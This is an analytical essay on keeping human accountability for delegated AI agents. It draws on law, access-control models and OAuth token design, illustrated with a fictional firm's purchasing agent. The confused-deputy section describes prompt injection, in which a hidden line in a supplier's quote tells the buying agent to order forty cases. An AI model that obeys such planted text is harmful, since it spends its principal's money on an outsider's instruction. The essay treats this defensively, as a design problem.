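Companies seem unprepared for even this limited duty. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published before the postponement by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart might show that Ana heads operations, but not that she had any training on the system or could switch it off.

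Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be enough for a regulator who investigates quickly, but a party can bring a contract claim years later.

### What the official frameworks add

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, issued by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, covers more of the chain than any of the statutes above. It calls on organisations to extend identity management to agents so that each agent's behaviour can be tracked and someone can be held accountable for it. It recommends recording delegations of authority and, as a rule of thumb, not letting users give an agent more permission than they have themselves, which is attenuation at the first link. It also divides duties within the organisation among senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users.

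It is voluntary, though. A company can ignore it without breaking the law, but may then find it harder to persuade a court that it took reasonable care.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced, is a different kind of document: a scientific agreement on research priorities with a companion report on managing agents. It has no legal force either. Under its principle of traceable identity, it should be possible to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. The companion report divides the work as follows:

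- **Model developers** supply verifiable information about a model's origin and capabilities, and signal changes, such as fine-tuning, that should trigger a fresh check of an agent's credentials.
- **Agent developers** build the systems that issue credentials, and design agents to carry proof of who authorised them and for what.
- **Deployers** set identity policies for their own circumstances, and manage credentials from issue to expiry.
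- **Cloud platforms** tie credentials to a trusted environment, so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere.

This is sensible engineering, since no single company controls all the necessary information. If the vendor updates the model behind the buyer, Ana may not know that the agent she approved has changed unless somebody tells her. When an agent keeps running after the user session that authorised it ends, the report leaves organisations in general to decide whether its credentials expire, transfer to another person or need fresh approval. For example, if Ana leaves Harbour Foods in April, her delegation to the buyer will still be valid for weeks.

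This principle does not specifically require any of the four groups to name the person who answers for an agent. All four could do their part and still leave an investigator with a valid credential and nobody to question. Singapore's own framework handles this better because it links identity to accountability for each agent.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In a February 2026 concept paper, it asked industry how to tie an agent's actions back to human authorisation, but it imposed no duties. Booth and colleagues proposed a project that would link specific user identities to agents and test existing identity standards with commercially available products, with a practice guide as the main output. They limited the first phase to agents inside enterprises and excluded outside agents from untrusted sources. That scope would cover Ana's delegation to the buyer, but not an unfamiliar selling agent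 that writes to it.

Comments on the concept paper closed on 2 April 2026. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration project as a future one. The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, offers a summary of the comments and a new online resource hub on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which the page uses in place of "AI"). The centre now takes feedback on a rolling basis and has yet to publish a draft project description. It has also started a blog series, with a post on weak identity practices in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. Ten months after the concept paper, NIST has produced useful advice but no finished method for binding an action to a human authorisation.

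Companies seem to agree that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports this consensus in its summary of responses to a separate NIST request about agent security.

The August post also warns that agents which ask for approval too often train people to click "allow" without thinking. This complicates the idea, common in law and policy, that more human approval means more accountability. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send login requests until a tired user accepts one. Such an approval would appear in the record as Ana's decision even though she had decided nothing. NIST argues from the analogy and offers no measurements of agent users, but the concern is reasonable. It suggests that a company trying to satisfy an oversight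 rule should ask for fewer approvals and make each one matter.

### China and the United Kingdom

China has gone furthest towards a public register. The Cyberspace Administration of China's 2026 implementation guide on agents calls for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, deployment method, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. A national standards committee is also drafting agent identity rules covering identifiers for both the software package and the running instance, which would distinguish instance 7 from the other buyers.

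A register of this kind leads most directly to the developer. For order 1182, it could identify the vendor of the buyer software without showing that Harbour Foods was using it or that Ana had set the limits. How much the register helps depends largely on whether it also covers the deployer. The guide also only calls for a platform, which does not mean that a working one exists.

The UK relies mostly on existing law. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, advised businesses that they are responsible for what their AI agents do, much as they are for employees, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance creates no new duty, but the consumer law behind it is binding. However, in a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised the possibility that autonomous systems could cause harm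 for which no person or company is liable. It discussed giving AI legal personality as one radical response.

Parliament has already decided who answers for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how a vehicle drives itself. The person in the driving seat is immune from most driving offences while the system is in control. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027. Parliament could assign responsibility this clearly because a regulator must approve each vehicle type before anyone uses it. A company needs no one's approval to use an AI purchasing agent, which it can set up in an afternoon.

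Few of these sources both bind and reach a person inside the company:

| Source | Link it concerns | Who has to act | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNCITRAL Model Law, Article 7 | Action to the person using the system | Nobody in advance; courts apply it | Only where a country enacts it |
| AB 316 | Harm to developer, modifier or user | Defendants in California lawsuits | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 26 | System to a competent human overseer | Deployers of high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
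| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Agent to delegation and accountable party | Organisations that deploy agents | No |
| Singapore Consensus | Agent to its authorisation | Developers, deployers and cloud platforms | No |
| NIST concept paper | Action to human authorisation | Nobody; it invited comments | No |
| Chinese implementation guide | Agent to developer | Mainly the authorities who would build the register | The register is still a proposal |
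| UK consumer guidance | Agent's conduct to the business using it | Businesses dealing with consumers | The underlying law does |

### Two precedents from finance

Financial regulators have required both for years. When an investment firm in the EU reports a trade to its regulator, it has to identify the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision and the one that executed it. If several people made the decision together, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set beforehand. This puts into law Bovens's option of letting one member answer for the group. If an algorithm made the decision, the firm enters an identifier unique to that code or trading strategy.

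A report can therefore identify an algorithm without identifying who is responsible for it. The EU's separate rules on algorithmic trading fill this gap by requiring the firm to be able to identify both the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order it sends to a trading venue. A legislature that copied only the reporting rule would get a register of agents that might not identify the people responsible for them.

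The analogy with agents has other weaknesses. All three instances of the buyer could share one algorithm identifier, so the report would not show which of them ordered the oil twice. A conventional trading algorithm follows rules that its developers wrote and tested, but the buyer can change course because of a sentence in a supplier's email, and an identifier for the code would do little to explain why. Financial regulators can also compare firms and spot missing entries because they receive trade reports in a standard format, whereas nobody collects Harbour Foods' purchase orders.

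Evidence that the identifiers changed anyone's conduct is weak. In 2021 the European Securities and Markets Authority concluded that the algorithmic trading rules had broadly met their objectives. But it reviewed the whole package, including testing and emergency controls, so the effect of naming the person or algorithm behind a trade cannot be separated from the effect of the other rules.

The UK's Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, starts with the people at the top of a firm and requires a written statement of responsibilities for each of them. Regulators approve senior managers before they take up the job, and can later fine or ban them. A firm also has to keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, which makes it harder for managers to claim that a failure was someone else's responsibility.

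The regulator can find a senior manager guilty only if it shows that the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the plan before the regime began. The final test is close to Thompson's view of what an executive has to foresee.

The case of Carlos Abarca shows how this applies to delegated technology. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, when it moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018. The system failed badly, and many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank checked whether its main supplier was ready and able to manage its own subcontractors. Ana could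 face similar criticism if she gave the buyer access to company money based on a vendor's assurances.

In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation of the regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. That is encouraging but not strong evidence, since the firms were assessing themselves for their own regulator, there was no comparison group, and banks were also under pressure from other post-crisis reforms in the same years. The survey makes it plausible that written responsibilities led managers to take more care, but it can't show how much misconduct this prevented.

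Even if the regime works well, part of its effect may depend on conditions that are missing for agents. Conduct rules also apply to most staff below the senior managers, and a trader who breaks them can lose a career, so the people a senior manager supervises have their own reasons to behave. The software Ana supervises has no such reasons, so she has to rely more on her controls. No regulator approved her appointment or will examine her decisions. Abarca's regulator could also compare his conduct with established practice for supervising suppliers, but there is much less agreement on what a reasonable manager should check before letting an agent spend €5,000 at a time.

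## Formal models: one principal, many roles

The law mostly leaves Harbour Foods to decide how Ana's three roles relate. Security engineers describe such arrangements with role-based access control, in which a company attaches permissions to roles and people get permissions only by holding roles. The idea dates from the multi-user computers of the 1970s. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) set out a family of models that later became the basis for a US standard.

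### Users, roles and sessions

The basic model has four sets: users, roles, permissions and sessions. A relation called UA pairs users with roles, and another pairs permissions with roles. Both are many-to-many, so one user can hold many roles and many users can hold the same role. A session belongs to one user for as long as it lasts, and in it the user activates some of the roles they hold. For a session s:

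roles(s) ⊆ {r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA}

The session then has the combined permissions of its active roles. Someone with a powerful role can leave it switched off for ordinary work.

Sandhu and colleagues define a user as a human being, although they mention that the concept could extend to autonomous agents. This choice determines whether user(s) leads to a person. If only people count as users, Ana is the user and buyer instance 7 is best treated as one of her sessions, so user(s) leads back to her. If the company registers instance 7 as a user, user(s) stops at instance 7.

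Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, define two forms of separation of duties. The static form specifies a set of roles and a number n of at least 2, and no user may hold n or more roles from the set. If the set contains the buyer and the payment checker and n = 2, nobody may hold both roles. If it contains four purchasing roles and n = 3, a user may hold any two of them but not three.

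The dynamic form lets a user hold conflicting roles but not activate them at the same time. A shop employee may be both a cashier and a cashier supervisor, but has to close the cash drawer before switching to the supervisor role, which allows them to approve corrections to the drawer.

The dynamic rule has a gap that matters for agents. Ferraiolo and colleagues describe it as covering roles "within or across a user's sessions", but their formal definition applies it to each session separately. Ana could run the buyer in one session and the payment checker in another at the same time without breaking the rule as defined. A cashier with one drawer could rarely do this, but people normally run agents in several sessions at once. Harbour Foods should therefore use the static form for these two roles.

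The 1996 model also omits two things that an accountability chain needs. It doesn't control sequences of operations, such as the steps from a purchase request to an order. Its roles carry permissions but no duties, so the model doesn't require whoever holds the buyer role to explain an order.

### "Ana as buyer"

A computer that receives a request also has to work out whose request it is. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) developed a logic for this, in which principals include people, machines, groups, roles and communication channels. Principal A "speaks for" principal B, written A ⇒ B, if a statement by A lets others conclude that B makes the same statement. For example, the connection from a terminal speaks for the user at that terminal.

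A person who adopts a role becomes a further principal, such as "Ana as buyer". An axiom links the two:

Ana ⇒ (Ana as buyer)

Any request from Ana therefore also counts as a request from Ana as buyer, but not the other way round. This makes Ana as buyer the weaker principal. If the bank lets Ana change the account's limits, it will still refuse the same request from Ana as buyer. If the ordering system accepts orders from Ana as buyer, it will also accept them from Ana.

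In this logic, Ana lets the agent impersonate her by declaring that buyer 7 ⇒ Ana. To delegate instead, she creates the principal "buyer 7 for Ana". Ana must state that she authorises the agent to act in this capacity when it cites her, and the agent must state that it accepts. Lampson and colleagues let such delegations expire after around 30 minutes, when the agent needs a new one. Ana's delegation to the buyer role, by contrast, lasts three months.

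### The anchoring condition

Both models can end a trace at a machine. An accountability chain needs an additional rule, which can be called the anchoring condition. A principal may hold any number of roles, but every role must have at least one accountable party, and every action must belong to one active role. If role(a) is the role in which an agent took action a, and owners(r) is the set of accountable parties for role r, the condition has two parts:

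1. For every action a, role(a) has exactly one value.
2. For every role r, owners(r) contains at least one person or organisation.

Therefore, owners(role(a)) always contains at least one person. Neither part depends on how many roles Ana holds, so she can take on a fourth or a fortieth and every role will still have an owner, though this does not guarantee that she can keep track of them all.

The first part is stricter than the standard, which requires systems to let users exercise several roles at once. Suppose one agent instance has both the buyer and the correspondent roles active and emails a supplier, "We'll take forty cases." It is unclear whether the email is an order or just correspondence. The company can avoid this ambiguity by allowing each instance only one active role or by recording a role with every action.

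The second part is harder to maintain. Sandhu and colleagues warn that rules requiring a minimum number of role holders may be difficult to implement, because the system may not detect that a holder has disappeared or be able to respond. If Ana leaves in April, the safest response is to suspend her roles until the company names a successor. But someone must first record her departure in the system, and purchasing stops during the suspension. The record also has to keep past owners, or order 1182 will appear to belong to her successor.

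### Reasons for having several roles

A single "office assistant" role owned by Ana would also satisfy the anchoring condition, but there are other reasons to use several roles. The most immediate is least privilege. The correspondent reads emails from strangers, and if it could also place orders, a malicious email might cause a purchase. Separation of duties also requires at least two roles.

Roles also provide continuity. Sandhu and colleagues observe that an organisation's functions usually change less often than the people who perform them. Ana's successor can take over three existing roles without anyone rebuilding the roles' permissions. In the logic of Lampson and colleagues, the job can be a principal, and different people speak for it at different times.

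Finally, separate roles can keep information in the context where it belongs. The talk *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* describes a model that turned a meeting into a list of tasks and reminded Alice to attend her own surprise party. The reminder would have been fine for anyone else on the list. If Ana also had an agent that handled sick leave, the buyer wouldn't need to know who was ill. Separate roles protect this information only if the agents' workspaces don't let them share memory or files.

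### One agent, several principals

The supplier correspondent is the reverse case, because it writes for Ana, for Ben and for the warehouse. Lampson and colleagues expected this, and give the example of a database server that acts for its clients in normal operation and for itself while recovering from a failure. In their notation, "correspondent for Ana" and "correspondent for Ben" are different principals, and the agent has to indicate which one is making each request. Role-based access control allows only one user per session, so the correspondent would need a separate session for each person it serves.

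Keeping the principals apart also limits the authority the agent can use. Suppose Ben may promise early payment but Ana may not. If the correspondent pools the permissions of everyone it works for, Ana can have it promise early payment on Ben's authority. The agent should use only the authority of the person who gave it the task. If one email commits both Ana and Ben, both should have to authorise it.

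The logic can't guarantee that the agent names the right person. Lampson and colleagues say that a principal who quotes another may be mistaken or lying. The correspondent can't pass as acting for the managing director, because nobody gave it that delegation. But it holds delegations from both Ana and Ben, and it could confuse them and attach the wrong one. Separate sessions reduce this risk because the system, not the agent, supplies the name.

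Withdrawing authority is also more complicated for a shared agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system, VERA, that keeps a shared agent accessible as long as at least one independent line of authorisation remains valid. The correspondent can therefore keep working for Ben if Ana leaves. Harbour Foods would still want to stop the tasks Ana started, but it can do that only if it knows which ones were hers.

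### Two agents that approve each other

Ana owns both the buyer and the payment checker. Suppose the buyer orders €4,000 of oil from a supplier that does not exist, and the payment checker approves the invoice. If the IT department registered the agents as two users, the setup complies with the static rule because no user holds both roles, even though Ana writes the instructions for both agents.

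Sandhu and colleagues identified this problem long before AI agents. Their rules work only if each person has exactly one user identifier. If somebody has two, "separation and cardinality controls break down". Registering agents as users gives Ana a separate identifier for each agent.

The same conclusion follows from the axioms of Lampson and colleagues. A payment that requires both "Ana as buyer" and "Ana as payment checker" seems to need two principals. But Ana speaks for each of them:

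- Ana ⇒ (Ana as buyer)
- Ana ⇒ (Ana as payment checker)
- Therefore Ana ⇒ (Ana as buyer) ∧ (Ana as payment checker)

The symbol ∧ means that both must make the request, and the last line shows that Ana can meet this requirement alone. If the payment rule instead names the two agents as independent principals, the derivation fails and the model no longer shows her control.

Some current research has the same limitation. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures how many participants must act together to bring about an outcome, such as deleting a file outside the workspace. It examines three coding agents in 13 configurations, using a list of 599 outcomes. In the "Ask" mode of OpenAI's Codex, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes need both the assistant and a human user. In "Auto" mode, the same number need the assistant and an AI reviewer. Both modes get the same separation score,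 an average of 1.467 participants per outcome, although "Auto" mode requires no human approval.

The method is good at finding permissions that a settings page doesn't show. Chen and colleagues found that the planning mode of another tool, OpenCode, could achieve everything its building mode could. But at Harbour Foods, the method would count two participants in a payment that Ana controls alone. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for managing the documents that agents rely on, has a rule that nobody may approve a version they wrote. It enforces the rule in the underlying interface, where a faulty app can't bypass it. This is sound engineering, but the rule compares identities, so a person with two identities could still approve their own version.

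A second agent may still be worth having because it could notice that forty cases is an unusual quantity, but it offers much less protection against fraud. Ferraiolo and colleagues explain that separation of duties is supposed to make fraud and major errors impossible without deliberate collusion, and that companies make collusion unlikely by choosing people with different skills or interests. Two copies of one model that follow the same manager's instructions have the same skills and interests.

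Harbour Foods should compare the owners of the roles instead of the agents:

owners(buyer) ∩ owners(payment checker) = ∅

The comparison has to use individual people, because Harbour Foods Ltd is ultimately answerable for both roles, and counting the company would make every pair overlap. The obvious fix is for Ben to take over the payment checker. Ana must then lose the ability to edit its instructions, because otherwise she could still control it.

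Ana and Ben presumably both report to a managing director, so their reporting lines meet there. Sandhu and colleagues discuss a supervisor role that inherits the permissions of two mutually exclusive roles, and let each organisation decide whether this is acceptable. Ferraiolo and colleagues forbid such a role by applying the static rule to inherited roles too. A managing director can supervise both people without inheriting permission to order or to pay, so the stricter rule seems workable in all but the smallest firms.

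### Three buyers and one budget

The buyer's €5,000 ceiling applies to each order, so it doesn't limit the total. Suppose Ana adds a weekly budget of €5,000, and the IT department stores it with each agent instance. If she starts three buyers on Monday, they can together spend €15,000 that week without any of them exceeding its limit.

Attenuation doesn't prevent this, because it compares each delegation only with the one above it and doesn't add up parallel delegations. If Ana may spend €5,000 a week herself, she can give each buyer a €5,000 limit, since no single limit exceeds her own. *Bounded Agents* (2026) includes a rule of this kind, in which authority passes along a chain that begins with a human and ceilings can only decrease. Its system also tracks cumulative limits within a session, but three sessions that Ana starts separately could each begin with a full budget.

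Several designs specify what the limit covers. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, caps spending under each credential and leaves control of total spending to the software that runs the agents. In *FactGate* (2026), which limits how much data agents can extract, all agents descended from one approved authorisation share a ledger, so creating more agents does not raise the limit. But a second approved authorisation for the same person has its own ledger, which doubles what that person can extract. If Ana approved each buyer separately, a budget built this way would still let her spend €15,000.

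The limit has to belong to Ana. Every order her buyers place then reduces one shared balance, and the system must check and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise three buyers could each see €5,000 available at 10:14 and all spend it. Ana's balance should come out of a company limit, because ten managers with separate budgets would recreate the problem one level up.

A shared balance is harder to maintain when agents run on different machines that may lose contact. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proves that even then, spending plus a cautious allowance for payments in progress can stay within the amount first issued. While contact is lost, each side may spend only what the system has reserved for it. If the three buyers have reserves of €2,000, €2,000 and €1,000, the third can't place an order for €1,500 even though the others have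 money to spare. A wholesaler can probably accept that restriction. The guarantee applies to each original grant, so Ana still needs a single grant for all three buyers.

### Responsibility anchors

In *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, Wang and Liu (2026) separate the units that do the work from the people who accept its risks. They call the working unit a human-agent cell, which consists of one person and their agents, working memory, tools, permissions and budget. A responsibility anchor is a person or formal organisational role with the authority to accept or reject the remaining risk in a software product or one area of it. An agent can't be an anchor, so counting agents is a poor way to find out how many people can refuse a decision.

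The number of anchors differs from the number of cells because adding workers doesn't give anyone a new right to refuse. The first three arrangements below come from Wang and Liu's discussion, and the last applies their definitions to a common situation:

| Arrangement | Cells | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| A founder goes from one coding agent to twenty | 1 | 1 |
| The founder hires three contractors, who bring their own agents | 4 | 1 |
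| Two engineers each have a final say over their own area | 2 | 2 |
| One engineer has a final say over the product, and so does a compliance officer who writes no code | 1 | 2 |

Two anchors are separate if neither can overrule the other without changing the company's rules. If Ben can refuse a payment and nobody can normally override him, he and Ana are separate anchors. If the managing director can routinely override him, Harbour Foods has one anchor, even if several people sign. Job titles aren't enough to determine which case applies. Wang and Liu recommend comparing the written rules, the technical permissions and what people actually do, and they treat an unresolved conflict among these as a missing approval path.

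With several anchors, a change needs acceptance from everyone whose area it affects. In Wang and Liu's example, a software team adds the status "expired" to an order system, which affects both orders and payments. If the order owner accepts the change but the payment owner hasn't decided, the change waits. If nobody has valid authority over payments, the change doesn't qualify for a decision. A record showing only that the agents finished and the tests passed would not distinguish these two cases.

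An anchor, who accepts a risk beforehand, is close to but not the same as an accountable party, who answers for the outcome. A company could have a release manager accept the risk and Ana answer for the outcome, but that would be unfair to Ana unless she could also say no. Wang and Liu present their framework as a theory that still needs testing, so it offers a clear way to describe such a firm but no evidence yet that firms organised like this make fewer mistakes.

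### Linking roles without exposing people

Both repairs at Harbour Foods depend on knowing which roles belong to the same person. Ferraiolo and colleagues require every compliant system to be able to list a user's roles. This is routine administration inside a company, but a similar list of someone's roles across the internet could reveal a great deal about their life.

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, raises this objection after a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, worries about identifiers that would let different services connect one person's activities. The problem is worse with agents than with ordinary web tracking because their instructions can reveal a person's aims and limits. A record of visits to airline websites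 shows an interest in flying, while an agent's instructions might show that the traveller has a medical condition, can't spend much and is going to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about.

Recent experiments support the concern. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, found that agents used online sources to answer intrusive questions about consenting volunteers and matched professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. A common identifier for all of a person's agents would make such profiling even easier.

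A separate pseudonym for each role is only a partial defence. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched pseudonymous accounts using only their text and found up to 68% of the true matches at 90% precision. The best method without a language model found almost none. The text came from people's own posts, and terse messages from a purchasing agent may reveal less.

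Privacy still gives companies a reason not to link everything. A method that misses a third of the matches leaves many people unidentified, whereas a shared identifier would miss nobody who used it. The method can still damage somebody's privacy, but with one match in ten wrong, it is too unreliable to replace proper records in deciding who answers for an order.

Flanagan's partial reply is that a service can often verify that an agent has the authority to do something without learning who granted it. The oil supplier needs to know that Harbour Foods will pay, not what Ana's other roles are. This works well for authorisation, but it doesn't settle a dispute months later, when somebody has to find the person behind the agent.

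Another reply is to keep the link between roles on the principal's side. Harbour Foods can enforce Ana's budget at the account that pays, and use its own records to compare the owners of its roles, without telling any supplier that the roles are connected. An auditor can inspect those records in confidence. This arrangement largely removes the conflict with privacy for the two failures above, although employees may reasonably object if the company uses the records to monitor more than their work.

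The conflict is harder to avoid when an outsider needs to know about common control. An auction site, for example, needs to know whether one person controls ten bidding agents. It could require each person to use a single pseudonym for all their agents on that site, and a different one elsewhere. The site could then count bidders without tracking them on other sites, such as a pharmacy or a job board. But somebody would have to ensure that nobody obtained two pseudonyms for the same site, and keep a record linking each pseudonym to a real person in case of fraud. Whoever held those records could connect a person's activity across sites, which the pseudonyms were meant to prevent. Paleka and colleagues warn that AI gives governments unprecedented power over people's privacy unless the law limits it, so this scheme would need firm legal limits on who could demand a link and for what purpose.

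## Technical designs: how delegated authority is recorded and checked

The principal "buyer 7 for Ana" has a close counterpart in software that companies already use. OAuth 2.0 is a set of standards that lets people give an app access to their data, for example a calendar app access to their diary, without sharing a password. The app receives a token, a short digital document that a service checks before it responds. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), also known as RFC 8693, extnds OAuth so that one token can name both the person who granted the authority and the party using it. It predates today's agents, but many proposals for agents build on it or try to fill its gaps.

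### Order 1182 with a token

Suppose Harbour Foods runs an authorization server, the system that issues its tokens, and the oil supplier has agreed to trust them. The order then takes four steps:

1. Ana signs in, and the server issues a token that identifies her. A field called `may_act` names buyer instance 7 as a party that may act for her.
2. At 10:10 the buyer asks the server for a token to use with the supplier. It sends Ana's token as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token", and requests permission to create orders.
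3. The server checks both tokens and Harbour Foods' policy, then issues a new token that is valid for ten minutes.
4. At 10:14 the buyer sends the order with the new token. The supplier's system checks that the token comes from Harbour Foods, is meant for this supplier, has not expired and covers creating orders.

The new token contains these fields:

| Field | Content for this order | What it tells the supplier |
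|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | Harbour Foods' authorization server | Who issued the token |
| `sub` (subject) | Ana | On whose behalf the agent is acting |
| `act` (actor) | Buyer instance 7 | Who is acting now |
| `aud` (audience) | The supplier's ordering system | Where the token is valid |
| `scope` | Create orders | What the token permits |
| `nbf` and `exp` | 10:10 and 10:20 | When it starts and stops being valid |

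The `act` field makes this delegation rather than impersonation, but the standard does not guarantee that a token will include it. The actor token is optional, and if the buyer leaves it out, the server can only issue a token that names Ana alone, so the supplier sees an order from Ana. Even when the server receives both tokens, it may issue a token that does not name the actor. Harbour Foods therefore has to configure its server to refuse requests without an actor token and to name the actor in every token it issues.

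The table also doesn't include the €5,000 limit. A scope is a list of short text labels, and each service defines what its own labels mean. If the label is just "create orders", the supplier's system would accept an order for €6,000 with the same token. Harbour Foods could agree on a more specific label with the supplier or use a later OAuth extension that describes individual transactions. Otherwise, it has to enforce the limit before it sends the order.

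The tokens in the standard's examples are "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A thief who copied the buyer's token at 10:11 could place orders until 10:20, and those orders would appear in the supplier's log as buyer 7's. Newer designs bind the token to a secret key held by the agent, so a copy is useless without the key.

The standard also allows a token to carry a pseudonym instead of Ana's name, and Harbour Foods could match the pseudonym to her in a dispute.

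### Earlier agents in the chain

Suppose the buyer passes the finished order to a dispatch agent, which sends it to the supplier. The dispatch agent exchanges the buyer's token for a new one, and the server records the history by placing one `act` field inside another:

```
"sub": "ana",
"act": {
  "sub": "dispatch-2",
  "act": {
    "sub": "buyer-7"
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. When the supplier decides whether to accept the order, it must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only". Even if the supplier had blocked buyer 7 after a previous mistake, it could not use buyer 7's presence in the history as a reason to refuse this order.

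The standard gives no reason for the rule, but a plausible one is that agents aren't required to sign their own steps, so the supplier has to trust the server's record of the history. The rule does little harm to accountability, since an investigator can still see that the order passed through buyer 7. Its drawback is mainly in security, because the supplier can't use the history to stop an order that began with a compromised agent.

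### Narrowing, expiry and revocation

Attenuation means each further delegation may narrow authority but never widen it. Ana's grant covers orders of up to €5,000, so the buyer could give the dispatch agent authority to send one €4,000 order to one supplier. A token exchange can narrow the scope this way, but the standard leaves it to the server's policy to prevent widening. Reece (2026) objects in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that a company receiving such a token can't verify for itself that every step narrowed the authority.

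Some tokens have attenuation built in. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that uses Macaroons, tokens to which any holder can add a restriction. The holder computes a new seal from the old one and passes on only the new seal. Removing the restriction would require the old seal, which the next holder doesn't have. Checking the seal requires the original secret, however, so Macaroons work better within one service than between unrelated parties. They also can't correct a bad initial grant. If software judges which permissions fit a task and chooses too broad a scope, the seal will still protect that choice.

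Expiry limits how long a mistake can last. Ana's delegation to the buyer role runs until 31 May, but each token lasts only ten minutes, so the server can check the delegation again whenever the buyer needs a new one. For an agent that restocks overnight, the server can issue a refresh token, which lets the agent obtain new tokens even after Ana's original credential has expired. If Ana leaves, Harbour Foods must then cancel the refresh token as well.

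Revocation is harder. If Ana withdraws the buyer's authority at 10:12, the buyer still has a token valid until 10:20. Under the standard, an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the first does not automatically cancel the second. Unless the supplier checks for revocation, it will accept the order at 10:14.

One remedy, described in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026), is to make an agent ask permission before each action and have the system check a kill switch every time. Revocation therefore takes effect on the agent's next action. However, every action has to wait for the check, and the agents have to stop if the checking system fails.

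This works well inside one company, but Reece argues that it is a poor fit between companies. If the supplier has to contact Harbour Foods about every order, it can't sell when Harbour Foods' server is down, and Harbour Foods learns whenever its agent's authority is used. The alternative is for the supplier to keep a recent copy of the list of revoked authorities. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, give a simple test of whether a copy is recent enough:

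current time − time the copy was issued ≤ min(limit for this level of risk, limit in company policy)

Suppose the supplier's copy dates from 10:05, and the two limits are 15 and 10 minutes. At 10:14 the copy is nine minutes old and passes the test, even though it doesn't include Ana's withdrawal at 10:12. From 10:16 the supplier would need a newer copy. A shorter limit reduces this delay but requires more frequent updates, so it makes sense to require a live check for large or irreversible payments and accept some delay for an olive oil order.

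### The confused deputy

Someone can mislead an agent into using its valid authority for the wrong person. Hardy described the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. One named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

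The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The compiler was a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and used the wrong one. Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities, which combine the name of a resource with the right to use it. To direct the output to a file, a customer would have to give the compiler permission to write to that file, which a customer without such permission for the billing file couldn't do.

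The supplier correspondent could make the same mistake. A warehouse clerk might ask it to send a supplier "the price file" and give the location of a confidential document in Ben's finance folder, which the correspondent can read because it also works for Ben. Reece recommends checking, for every action, both that the agent may do this kind of thing and that the person it is acting for is entitled to the particular resource. The second check would stop the email, because the clerk has no right to Ben's document. Giving the agent all the clerk's permissions would also provide the second check, but then anyone who took over the agent could do everything the clerk can.

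Neither check helps if an agent is tricked into doing something Ana is entitled to do. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text that an agent reads as an instruction. For example, a supplier's quote could contain a hidden line telling the buyer to order forty cases of oil. The order would pass both checks because the buyer is allowed to create orders, Ana is allowed to buy oil, and the token is valid.

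Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat this as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted content triggers actions under a person's authority. Their review of 89 sources recommends separately tracking who passed authority to whom and where the information that prompted an action came from. The buyer may learn the price of oil from the supplier's email, but the email shouldn't be able to authorise a purchase. The distinction is sensible but hard to enforce when a language model mixes authorised instructions and outside information in the same context.

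### From identifiers to delegation credentials

Early proposals focused on identifying the agent. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system an identifier, like an aircraft's tail number. The identifier would be linked to information such as safety certificates, past incidents or the name of the company running the system. An instance's ID could also include the instance that started it, so an investigator could trace a misbehaving agent to its source.

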